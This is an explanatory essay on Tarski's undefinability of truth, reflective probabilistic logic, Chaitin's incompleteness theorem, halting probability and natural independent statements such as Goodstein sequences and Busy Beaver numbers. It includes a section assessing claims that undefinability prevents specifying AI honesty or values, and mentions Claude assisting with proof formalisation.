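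The second version is the first version with true arithmetic as T. Raatikainen makes the general point that defining a set in a structure is the same as representing it in that structure's complete theory. Tarski's theorem applies to true arithmetic, although Gödel's does not, because Tarski's proof does not require that a program can recognise the axioms.

### Definability is more than computability

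A formula can define a set that no program can compute. "This program never halts" is an ordinary Π₁ formula, although no program decides which programs it is true of. The gap between truth and computation is therefore much wider than the one in the halting problem:

| Set | Can a program decide it? | Can a program list it? | Does a formula of arithmetic define it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofs in PA | yes | yes | yes |
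| Theorems of PA | no | yes | yes |
| Sentences that PA does not prove | no | no | yes |
| True sentences of arithmetic | no | no | no |

Even if programs could consult a box that correctly determines whether any given program halts, they could not decide arithmetical truth. A formula of arithmetic can describe what the box does, so anything those programs decide is definable in arithmetic, and arithmetical truth is not. A second box could answer halting questions about programs that use the first, a third could do the same for programs that use the second, and so on, but no finite number of boxes is enough to decide arithmetical truth.

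Incompleteness follows almost immediately. The set of PA's theorems is definable in arithmetic but the set of arithmetic truths is not, so the two sets differ. If PA is sound, every theorem is true, so the sets can differ only if some truth is not a theorem.

This argument covers some theories that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem does not. Suppose we add every true Π₁ sentence to PA as an axiom. No program can recognise the new axioms, so Gödel's theorem does not apply. The extended theory proves Con(PA), and it proves Goldbach's conjecture if the conjecture is true. But a formula of arithmetic still defines its axioms, and hence its theorems, so the theory cannot prove every arithmetical truth. The argument is weaker than Gödel's in other respects, since it assumes soundness and does not produce a particular unprovable sentence.

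According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel was trying in 1930 to prove the consistency of analysis from that of arithmetic. He needed a notion of truth, ran into the liar paradox and concluded that arithmetic could not define its own truth, which led him to incompleteness. Some philosophers around him in Vienna regarded truth as a suspect or even nonsensical notion, so he worked hard to remove it from his published incompleteness proof, and introduced ω-consistency for that purpose.

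### Where truth can be defined

Tarski also showed how to define truth for arithmetic, in a richer language. The definition works upwards from simple sentences to complex ones:

- An equation between particular numbers is true if both sides have the same value.
- ¬A is true if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if A and B are both true.
- ∀x A(x) is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true.

These clauses settle the truth of every sentence, but they are not yet a formula, since they explain "true" in terms of "true". Arithmetic can avoid this kind of circularity when defining provability, because one number can encode every step of a proof. The same method fails for truth because the truth of a universal sentence depends on infinitely many instances. A language that can quantify over *sets* of numbers can define arithmetical truth: a sentence is true if it belongs to a set of sentences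 that obeys all the clauses. ZFC can therefore define arithmetical truth, though not the truth of its own sentences. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare credit Tarski with positive results as well as a negative one, since he found conditions under which Convention T can be met and conditions under which it cannot.

Arithmetic can also define truth for sentences of limited complexity. Any sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, in alternating blocks of ∃ and ∀. A sentence with a single ∃ block is true if some number passes a finite calculation, which arithmetic can express. A sentence of the form "there is an x such that for all y …" is true if some number can replace x so that no y gives a counterexample. Each further block adds a quantifier to the truth formula too, so for every n there is a formula Trueₙ that covers sentences with up to n blocks, but no single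 formula covers all n. The liar sentence for Trueₙ is equivalent to the statement that Trueₙ does not hold of it. This causes no contradiction, because the sentence is too complex for Trueₙ to cover, so Trueₙ does not hold of it and the sentence is true. Saitou and Noguchi report that several results whose proofs rely on these partial truth predicates have not yet been machine-checked.

In 1975 Saul Kripke showed how a language can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences if some of them have no truth value. Initially the predicate applies to nothing. Sentences that do not use the word "true", such as "7 is prime", get their values from the facts. At the next stage, "'7 is prime' is true" becomes true, then "'"7 is prime" is true' is true", and so on. Once a sentence has a value, it keeps it. The process continues through infinitely many stages and beyond, until a stage adds no new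 values. At that point a sentence S and the sentence "S is true" are both true, both false or both without a value. The liar sentence never gets a value, because it could get one only if it already had one. "This sentence is true" does not get one either, although it could have either value without contradiction.

The drawback is that the language cannot express which of its own sentences lack a truth value. If it had a predicate for "has no truth value", the sentence "This sentence is false or has no truth value" would bring the paradox back. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) adds that many useful self-referential properties become undefined along with the pathological ones.

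Another approach assigns degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In Jan Łukasiewicz's logic, the value of ¬A is 1 minus the value of A, so the liar sentence can have the value ½. Greg Restall showed in 1994 that this approach fails once it includes full arithmetic. *Infinitesimally False* explains the problem with a sentence R that is equivalent to "for some n, Rₙ is false". Here Rₙ joins n copies of R by a strict kind of "and" that adds up their shortfalls from 1. If R is completely true, so is every Rₙ, which makes R false. If R falls short by any amount, however small, enough copies bring the value down to 0, so some Rₙ is completely false and R is completely true. The essay proposes adding infinitesimal shortfalls, but acknowledges that the result may just be another hierarchy of theories, each able to define truth only for smaller ones.

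*Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) restricts Convention T to meaningful sentences and uses intuitionistic logic to reason about truth. This logic does not assume that every sentence is either true or false. Changing the logic alone would not be enough, since L ↔ ¬L is contradictory in intuitionistic logic too.

Finally, one can leave truth undefined and give axioms for it, by adding to PA a new symbol True and the equivalence True(⌜S⌝) ↔ S for each sentence S that does not contain the new symbol. The resulting theory is consistent if PA is, and it proves no new arithmetical sentences, because any given proof uses only finitely many of the equivalences and some Trueₙ can replace True in all of them. If the axioms are instead general versions of Tarski's clauses, and induction extends to formulas that contain True, the theory can prove that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth.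 It can then prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of PA is true, which implies Con(PA). PA itself can express the truth of its theorems only piecemeal, with a separate sentence "if S is provable, then S" for each S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes these *reflection principles* as partially expressing PA's soundness.

### Replacing truth with probability

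Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a different compromise in a 2013 draft paper. Their language cannot define its own truth, but it can contain a symbol for a function that assigns a probability to every sentence in the language, including sentences about the function itself.

Let T be a consistent theory such as ZFC, and add a new function symbol Pr to its language. An assignment P of numbers between 0 and 1 to the sentences of the extended language is *coherent* if it comes from some way of weighting the possible interpretations, so that P(φ) is the total weight of those where φ is true. Contradictions then get 0 and logical truths get 1. P should also give probability 1 to everything that T proves. The aim is for Pr, inside the language, to describe P itself. Ideally, for all rational numbers a and b,

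a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

But this is impossible for the same reason that a truth predicate is. Take a sentence G equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the principle requires P to assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, and therefore to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1, and the principle then requires P(G) to be less than 1.

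The authors therefore kept only one direction:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows how this avoids a contradiction from sentences like the liar. Suppose G is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.4. If P(G) were above 0.4, P would give probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) is above 0.4", and therefore probability 0 to G. If P(G) were below 0.4, P would give G probability 1. Both cases contradict themselves, so P(G) is exactly 0.4. P gives probability 1 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.3999 and 0.4001", and to every narrower interval around 0.4, but only 0.4 to "Pr(⌜G⌝) is below 0.4".

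The proof that such a P exists uses a *fixed-point theorem* from topology:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give T's theorems probability 1. It is not empty, a weighted average of two members is again a member, and it is compact (roughly, closed and bounded).
2. For any P in A, write down every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b, with Pr in place of P. Let f(P) be the set of assignments in A that give all these statements probability 1.
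3. f(P) is never empty. Take any interpretation of T, let Pr stand for P in it, and put all the weight there. T's axioms do not mention Pr, so nothing conflicts.
4. If P₁, P₂, … approach P, and assignments taken from f(P₁), f(P₂), … approach Q, then Q is in f(P). This is because an open interval that contains P(φ) also contains Pₙ(φ) from some point on. The step would fail for exact statements such as "Pr(⌜φ⌝) = 0.4", which could be true of P and false of every Pₙ.
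5. Kakutani's theorem says that under these conditions some P belongs to f(P). That P satisfies the principle.

The proof does not show how to calculate P, and no program can. Suppose a program could compute P(φ) to any desired accuracy. Rounding the result would give a program s that outputs "yes" for every theorem of T, "no" for every sentence T refutes, and one or the other for every other sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence D equivalent to "s outputs 'no' for D". If s outputs "no" for D, T can verify this by calculation and so proves D, but then s should have output "yes". If s outputs "yes", T can verify that too and so refutes D, but then s should have output "no". The argument does not use the reflection principle, so it rules out every computable assignment that is coherent and gives T's theorems probability 1.

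Requiring certainty about all arithmetical truths would have even worse consequences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers a framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir in which arithmetical sentences keep their standard interpretation. It shows that no probability assignment in this framework is definable in arithmetic, because defining one would amount to defining arithmetical truth.

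Although P satisfies the reflection principle, the walkthrough notes that it cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows the stronger result that P must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the principle. Now take the sentence G that is equivalent to Pr(⌜G⌝) < 1. P(G) is 1, so P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜G⌝) being below 1, but also to its being above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. This is possible only if the gap between Pr(⌜G⌝) and 1 is infinitesimal. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that P therefore assigns probability 0 to the ordinary natural numbers being the right interpretation of arithmetic.

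Other variants have different trade-offs. *We prove the existence of a probability distribution over a theory T* requires only that overestimates and underestimates of an expected value balance out. For some quantities, a distribution can meet this condition and also assign probability 1 to meeting it. *How to express self-referential probability* adapts Kripke's construction, and for some sentences it may establish only that their probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

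The 2013 paper concluded that undefinability is in some sense an artefact of demanding infinite precision. This is a fair comment on the liar paradox. But a probability is not a truth value, and no program can compute the paper's assignment of probabilities, so an AI system could not run it.

### Does undefinability prevent us from specifying honesty or good values?

Several authors have applied Tarski's theorem to AI, with varying care. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) claims only that a system reasoning in the language of arithmetic cannot define a complete truth predicate for its own arithmetical sentences, which is correct. Pentera (2026), a report from a security company, claims much more. It lists things people want from AI, such as a model that can audit itself, score its own confidence and tell us when it is wrong, equates them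 with "a system that contains its own truth predicate", and calls this mathematically impossible. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) similarly argues that no policy can disclose every truth about a system.

Tarski's theorem restricts one kind of program specification. Suppose we want an arithmetical formula Honest(x) that is true of exactly the programs that assert only true sentences of arithmetic. For any sentence A, there is a program that prints A and stops. Honest would be true of that program exactly when A is true, so it would define truth in arithmetic. The theorem rules out such a definition, so the formula cannot exist.

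But that is a limit on the language of the specification. ZFC can express the requirement, and so can arithmetic if the program asserts only sentences of some fixed complexity. Arithmetic can also express a stricter requirement, that the program must attach a PA proof to every assertion. A simple program can check those proofs, and if PA is sound, everything the program asserts is true. However, the program then cannot assert truths that PA cannot prove. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) likewise defines an accurate system as one that never makes a false claim but may abstain. By that definition a system that always abstains is accurate, and the paper's impossibility result concerns combining accuracy with trust and human-level reasoning.

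Suppose an airline's chatbot must never misstate a flight time. The relevant sentences have the form "flight F leaves at time t", and such a sentence is true if the timetable lists t as the departure time for F. This definition satisfies Convention T for every sentence it has to cover. None of those sentences is about truth or the code numbers of other sentences, so none of them can be a liar sentence. It may still be hard to keep the timetable correct, or to decide whether "around nine" misstates a 9:20 departure, but those are ordinary difficulties of specifying real systems.

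Most of Pentera's examples are closer to the chatbot than to arithmetic. One can test a model's confidence scores by checking whether about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are correct. This requires outcomes for those claims, not a definition of truth for all possible sentences. The transparency argument has the same gap. It shows that no predicate can be sound and cover every sentence, but a useful disclosure policy covers only certain facts. Honesty in the everyday sense requires a speaker's assertions to match their beliefs, even if those beliefs are mistaken, so the hard part is finding out what a system believes.

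*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a different mistake. It offers a "Tarski-style" proof that no formal theory contains a formula defining artificial general intelligence, but it argues only that no sound theory can *prove* the formula for exactly the right systems, because a program could then list those systems. A formula can define a set that no program can list. For example, a short formula defines the programs that never halt, although no sound theory proves "never halts" for exactly those programs.

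A footnote to *Infinitesimally False* raises a worry about *interpretability*, the attempt to work out what an AI system is thinking about. If no theory of meaning works for its own language, perhaps people can interpret only systems that are less capable than they are. The footnote calls this inference naive, but it has some basis. Two languages cannot each define truth for the whole of the other, because each could then define its own truth by going through the other. However, "less capable" here means "less expressive", which has little to do with how well a system plans or writes code. An interpreter also rarely needs a theory covering every sentence a system could represent.

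It is hard to find anyone who applies Tarski's theorem directly to human values. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) mentions a related claim, that an accurate description of human values may be uncomputable because those values may lead to contradictions. But if two values contradict each other, the problem is that nothing satisfies both, and a more powerful computer or a richer language would not change that.

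Vagueness is a separate problem from undefinability. Every sentence of arithmetic is true or false, with no borderline cases, yet no arithmetical formula defines arithmetical truth. "Harmful" and "fair" do have borderline cases, on which competent speakers disagree or have no settled view. A richer language can define arithmetical truth but would not make "harmful" any less vague, whereas stipulating a threshold, such as a maximum dose, would. Tarski's theorem would apply to a specification of good values only if the specification had to settle the truth of every sentence in its own language. The rule "assert S exactly when S is true", applied to every sentence S, would have to do that, but "Do not poison anyone" does not, even if it is hard to spell out what counts as poison.

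## What does Chaitin's theorem say about randomness and proof?

Gödel and Tarski each built a special sentence for their proofs, but anyone can produce the sentences in Chaitin's theorem by tossing a coin to get a string of 0s and 1s and then writing "no program much shorter than this string prints it". Nearly all of these sentences are true, but any given theory proves only finitely many of them.

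### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. A program of a few words can print a million zeros. A short program can also print the first million binary digits of π, even though they look like coin tosses. For a million actual coin tosses, usually no program is much shorter than one that contains the whole string. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s.

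K depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant. Suppose that an interpreter for language B, written in language A, takes c bits. Any B program becomes an A program if we put the interpreter in front of it, so

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

Swapping the languages in the same argument gives a bound in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than some fixed number of bits, whatever x is. That number may be thousands of bits, so K means little for short strings. For any particular string, we can design a language in which a one-bit program prints it.

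A simple count shows that most strings are nearly incompressible:

- There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits.
- There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1 programs shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string.
- So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings have K(x) < n − k. As a fraction of all n-bit strings, that is below 2⁻ᵏ.

Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. K(x) is never much greater than the length of x, because a program can always quote x in full. A string is called *random* if its complexity is close to its length.

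Any theory containing Q proves every true upper bound on K, because "K(x) ≤ n" is a Σ₁ sentence. The lower bound "K(x) > n" is Π₁. It means that no program of n bits or fewer ever outputs x, and we can't confirm this by running the programs because some of them never halt.

### From Berry's paradox to Chaitin's proof

Berry's paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words", as Kritchman and Raz word it in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010). The phrase has ten words, so it seems to define a number that no phrase of that length can define. The problem is the word "definable", which, like "true", leads to paradox when a language applies it to its own phrases.

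If we replace "definable in under eleven words" with "printed by a program of at most n bits", the paradox becomes a proof that no program computes K. If one did, we could add a loop that tries strings in order until it finds one with K(x) > n, and then prints it. This program would take a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. For large n that total is less than n, so a program shorter than n bits would print a string that no program of at most n bits can print, which is a contradiction.

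Chaitin's proof, published in full in 1974, replaces computing K with proving statements about K. It applies to any consistent, effectively axiomatised theory T that contains Q.

1. Write a program that goes through T's proofs one by one until it finds a proof of a sentence of the form "K(x) > n", for a fixed n. It then outputs that x and stops.
2. The program's length is again a constant plus roughly log₂ n. Choose n large enough for this to be less than n.
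3. Suppose T proves "K(x) > n" for some string. Then the search succeeds, and the x it outputs has a program shorter than n bits. T can confirm this by calculation, so it proves "K(x) ≤ n" as well as "K(x) > n", and is inconsistent.

A consistent T therefore proves no sentence "K(x) > n" for this n or any larger one, and the search runs forever. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) points out that x, unlike Berry's number, is the first of its kind to turn up in the list of proofs, not the smallest. That is why a program can search for it. The proof also relies on the fact that K does not count running time. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, calls this the key to the argument, because the search may take very long without making the program any longer.

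For example, suppose the search program for T takes 10,000 bits plus twice log₂ n. (Writing each binary digit of n twice is a simple way to let the program detect where n ends.) For n = 10,100, log₂ n is about 13.3, so the program takes fewer than 10,030 bits. This is less than 10,100, so T proves no sentence of the form "K(x) > 10,100".

There are 2^10,200 possible results of 10,200 coin tosses. Fewer than 2^10,101 programs have 10,100 bits or fewer, so the fraction of results x with K(x) ≤ 10,100 is below 2⁻⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. If x is the result of the tosses, "K(x) > 10,100" is therefore almost certainly a true sentence that T cannot prove.

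The same bound implies that T can prove only finitely many strings to be random. If "random" means that K(x) is at least the length of x minus ten, then any random string longer than 10,110 bits has K(x) > 10,100. T cannot prove this for any string, so it can prove randomness only for strings of at most 10,110 bits.

### The halting probability Omega

Chaitin later packed the halting problem into a single number. It uses *self-delimiting* programs, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another, so a machine reading bits one at a time knows when a program is complete. The *halting probability* is

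Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p. If the only halting programs were 0, 10 and 110, Ω would be ½ + ¼ + ⅛, or 0.111 in binary.

Ω is called the halting probability because it is the probability that an endless series of coin tosses, read as bits, begins with a program that halts. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, objects that Ω is not the probability of choosing a halting program from the set of all finite strings. For the set {0, 10, 11}, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1, because every endless series of tosses begins with one of the three strings. But if we first choose the number of tosses at random, and all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of getting one of the three is at most ½. The objection is correct about finite strings, but it does not affect the interpretation based on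 endless series.

Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. They would run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p stopped, until the total reached the number those n bits represent. Ω exceeds that number by at most 2⁻ⁿ. A program of n bits or fewer that stopped later would push the total past Ω, so any such program still running at that point will never stop. A program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is short, so a modest number of Ω's bits would settle the conjecture, though only after an impractically long calculation.

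Ω's bits are therefore random. Given the first n of them, a program could list every string that programs of up to n bits print, and then print a string that isn't on the list. That string has complexity above n, so the first n bits of Ω must have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

Because Ω is random, a sound theory T can settle only finitely many of its bits, even if they are scattered. Calude and Jürgensen give a proof along these lines in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005). Suppose T settled infinitely many bits. A program could find k of them by listing T's theorems, and we could then describe Ω up to the last of those k by supplying only the other bits. This saves k bits, while the length of the search program is the same however large k is. For large enough k, the description would be too short for a random sequence.

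The number of bits of Ω that a theory can determine depends on the programming language used to define Ω. Around 2000 the logician Robert Solovay constructed a language for which ZFC can determine no bits of Ω, provided that ZFC proves no false arithmetical sentences. Roughly, the language's interpreter searches ZFC's theorems for any claim about a bit of its own Ω. If it found one, it would make more programs halt, changing Ω so that the claim became false.

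### Do the theorems contain more information than the axioms?

Chaitin thought his theorem explained why incompleteness occurs. In 1974 he wrote that axioms containing fewer than t bits of information cannot yield theorems containing t bits. He later compared this to being unable to derive a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms.

Taken literally, this is false. Let x be a random string of a million bits, read as a number. PA proves "x = x" in one line. That sentence has a complexity of about a million bits, because anyone who has it can read off x. Calude and Jürgensen use the example "n + 1 = 1 + n". Every theory with infinitely many theorems has theorems of arbitrarily high complexity, because only finitely many sentences have a complexity below any given bound. Don Fallis made this point against Chaitin in 1996.

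Chaitin's theorem restricts what a sentence *asserts* about the complexity of a string, and the complexity of the sentence itself is a different matter. With the x just described, and assuming that PA is consistent and that the 10,100-bit bound holds for it, all four combinations occur:

| True sentence | Complexity of the sentence | Does PA prove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | low | yes |
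| x = x | high | yes |
| Con(PA) | low | no |
| K(x) > 10,100 | high | no |

The confusion is still common. *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025) describes the theorem as saying that a theory cannot prove any statement whose own complexity exceeds some constant, and suggests on that basis that facts about complicated microscopic states may be unprovable in a theory of quantum gravity. The distinction also matters for attempts to apply the theorem to certifying AI systems.

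Chaitin conceded in 1992 that axioms that prove infinitely many theorems must prove arbitrarily complex ones. His revised principle was that axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem *asserting* that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. This is correct, but as Salehi says, it only restates the incompleteness theorem.

Scholars still disagree about whether the bound measures anything about the theory. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) puts the bound at roughly the length of the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems. This is correct as an upper limit, because the search program consists mostly of a program that does this. The philosopher Michiel van Lambalgen argued in 1989 that the complexity of axioms is not a good measure of their information. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*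 (2005), denies that a theory's complexity determines its bound. He says that some extremely complex theories are weak and have a small bound, while some simple ones are strong and have a much larger bound.

A complex but weak theory is easy to construct. We can choose a million sentences that PA proves, such that none of them follows from Q and the others, and toss a coin for each to decide whether to add it to Q. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than a million bits lists the theorems of the resulting theory. But this theory proves only what PA proves, so if PA cannot prove "K(x) > 10,100" for any x, neither can the new theory.

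The bound also depends on the programming language used to define complexity. We can define a language in which the one-bit program "0" searches ZFC's theorems for one of the form "K(x) > 1", where K is complexity in that same language, and outputs x. Every other program is a 1 followed by an ordinary program. By Chaitin's argument, if ZFC is consistent, neither ZFC nor PA can prove that any specific string needs more than one bit in this language, even though ZFC is far stronger than PA.

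For a fixed language, the bound carries a little information about a theory's strength. As Salehi notes, if one theory has a higher bound than another, it must prove something that the other does not. But infinitely many theories of different strengths share the same bound, so a theory can prove more than another without having a higher bound. Raatikainen also rejects the description of Chaitin's result as the strongest possible incompleteness theorem. Any question of the form "is K(x) ≤ n?" translates mechanically into a single question about whether some program halts, but not all halting questions translate back in this way.

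Calude and Jürgensen tried to rescue the original principle with a different measure,

δ(x) = H(x) − |x|

where H is complexity for self-delimiting programs and |x| is the length of x. The sentences "n + 1 = 1 + n" then stop being a problem, since their complexity grows no faster than their length. The main theorem of the 2005 paper is that for any sound theory with enough arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has δ above N. The paper concludes that sentences with a higher δ are unprovable because they are too complex.

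The theorem holds, but for a reason that makes it useless as an explanation. A program can quote any grammatical sentence in full, followed by a fixed end marker, so H exceeds the sentence's length by at most a constant. Grenet (2009), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrects a mistake in the original definition of the measure and remarks that this bound applies to *all* well-formed formulas. It therefore applies to unprovable and false sentences as well as theorems.

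Salehi makes a similar point with a different argument. For any sentence S, "if 0 = 1 then S" is a theorem of logic, and its δ is at most slightly lower than that of S. If some sentence S had a δ far enough above N, the δ of this theorem would also be above N, even though every theory proves it. Salehi presents this as a refutation of the measure, but together with Grenet's remark, it is better read as showing that no grammatical sentence has such a high δ.

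The 2005 paper also claims that the probability of a true sentence of length n being provable tends to zero as n grows. But it counts theorems as a share of all strings of n symbols, most of which are ungrammatical. The share of theorems among grammatical sentences does not tend to zero, because for every sentence S, "0 = 0 or S" is a theorem only a few symbols longer.

Salehi asks whether any way of assigning weights to theories could satisfy Chaitin's principle that no theory proves a heavier one. Giving every theory the same weight trivially works. If only equivalent theories may have the same weight, suitable weights still exist, but no program can compute them for first-order logic. A sentence is a theorem of logic exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction, so a program that computed the weights could decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

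### A proof of the second theorem from the surprise examination

Chaitin's argument shows that there are unprovable truths without identifying one, so it does not lead to the second incompleteness theorem the way Gödel's does. Kritchman and Raz found another route to that theorem, based on a puzzle in which a teacher announces that an exam will be held next week on a day the students cannot predict. The students reason that it cannot be on Friday, since by Thursday night they would know. With Friday excluded, it cannot be on Thursday either, and so on back to Monday.

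Let L be a bound for T from Chaitin's theorem, and consider the first 2^(L+1) numbers. Fewer than 2^(L+1) programs have L bits or fewer, so at least one of these numbers has complexity above L. Let m be how many do. The value of m corresponds to the day of the exam.

1. T proves that m is at least 1, by counting programs.
2. Suppose m is exactly 1. Then all the other numbers have short programs, and T can prove this for each of them by running those programs. By elimination, T proves that the remaining number has complexity above L. By Chaitin's theorem, T is then inconsistent.
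3. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2. T can carry out this reasoning itself. If T also proves Con(T), it proves that m is at least 2.
4. Now suppose m is exactly 2. Again T can prove that all the others have short programs, and it has already proved that at least two numbers do not. It therefore proves that each of the remaining two has complexity above L, which leads to the same contradiction. So T proves that m is at least 3.
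5. Repeating this, T eventually proves that m is greater than 2^(L+1), although there are only 2^(L+1) numbers to count. So T is inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). With L = 10,100, the chain has about 2^10,101 steps, a number with more than 3,000 digits, but the argument works for any finite number of steps.

Coquand's version of the proof works without counting. It shows first that the numbers from 0 to some N cannot all have short programs, then that those from 1 to N cannot, then those from 2 to N, until none are left. Coquand compares this to the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. He had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write all the code for the proof in Agda, a program that checks proofs. Claude got stuck on how to bound, inside the theory, the number of steps a program takes, and completed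 the proof after Coquand suggested a known method. He reports that such work still needs constant supervision.

Kritchman and Raz also suggest that the second theorem resolves the original puzzle. They interpret "the students know that the exam is tomorrow" as "the students can prove that it is tomorrow, and cannot prove that it is on any other day". The second half matters because students with inconsistent assumptions could prove that the exam is on any day. On Thursday night, the students can prove that the exam is on Friday, but they know this only if their assumptions, including the teacher's announcement, are consistent, which they cannot prove from those assumptions. If they believe their assumptions are consistent anyway, they can rule out Friday, but they cannot then rule out Thursday, because that would require a proof that Friday is impossible. The teacher can therefore hold a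 surprise exam on any day from Monday to Thursday.

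## Where do unprovable statements turn up, and do they hold back AI mathematicians?

The unprovable sentences described so far are about proofs, consistency or program length, which most mathematicians never study. Independent statements also occur in number theory, combinatorics and set theory, but the known examples are still unusual after almost a century of searching.

### Goodstein sequences

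In 1944, the English logician Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about sequences that anyone can compute. Each sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. You get the next number by replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1. You then write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

Starting from 3, or 2 + 1, the first step gives 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and the second gives 4 − 1 = 3. This last 3 contains no 4 to replace, so the sequence then falls to 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4 is very different:

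| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 7 | 109 | 2·7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, but the sequence does reach 0. The number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

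The reason is in the last column, which lists ordinals below ε₀, the ones Gentzen used to prove PA consistent. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 from the number lowers it. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

PA proves that the sequence reaches 0 for each particular starting number, since each such statement is a true Σ₁ sentence. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it for all starting numbers at once (if PA is consistent). The starting numbers 4 = 2² and 16 = 2^(2²) correspond to the ordinals ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and taller towers of 2s give ordinals that climb towards ε₀. A proof that covers every starting number needs Gentzen's induction principle for all these ordinals at once, which PA cannot prove. The lengths of the sequences give one way to make this precise, since the number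 of steps, as a function of the starting number, eventually outgrows every computable function that PA can prove has a value for every input.

Paris and Leo Harrington had found an example in combinatorics in 1977. For any positive integers k, c and m, there is an N such that, however we colour the k-element subsets of {1, …, N} with c colours, there is a set of at least m of these numbers whose k-element subsets all have the same colour and whose size is at least as large as its smallest number. PA can prove the version without the last condition, which is a standard theorem of Frank Ramsey's, but it cannot prove this stronger one.

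ZFC proves both results easily, so they are within reach of a mathematician who is willing to use infinite sets. The *continuum hypothesis*, however, is independent of ZFC itself. It states that every infinite set of real numbers can be matched one-to-one with either the natural numbers or the whole set of reals. Gödel proved in the late 1930s that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. Both proofs assume that ZFC is consistent.

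Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC does not make any new arithmetical sentences provable, so whether a given program halts cannot depend on the hypothesis. Set theorists also disagree about whether the hypothesis has a definite truth value, whereas every program either halts or does not.

### Busy Beaver numbers

Another way to see how close independence comes is to ask how small a program can be if ZFC can't settle whether it halts. In 1962, Tibor Radó supplied a convenient scale, based on Turing machines whose tape holds only 0s and 1s. Each machine has a set of internal conditions, called *states*, and a rule for each pair of state and symbol that determines what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The Busy Beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes on a blank tape, counting only machines that eventually halt.

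Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it had halted. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n. The values for two, three and four states are 6, 21 and 107.

In July 2024 The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, announced the fifth Busy Beaver value in *BB(5) = 47,176,870*. A contributor known as mxdys had written the proof in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. The value was the first new one in over 40 years, and a laptop can check the proof in about ten hours. In July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate the proof into Lean, another proof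 checker, for all but two of the machines. The last two followed within eleven days.

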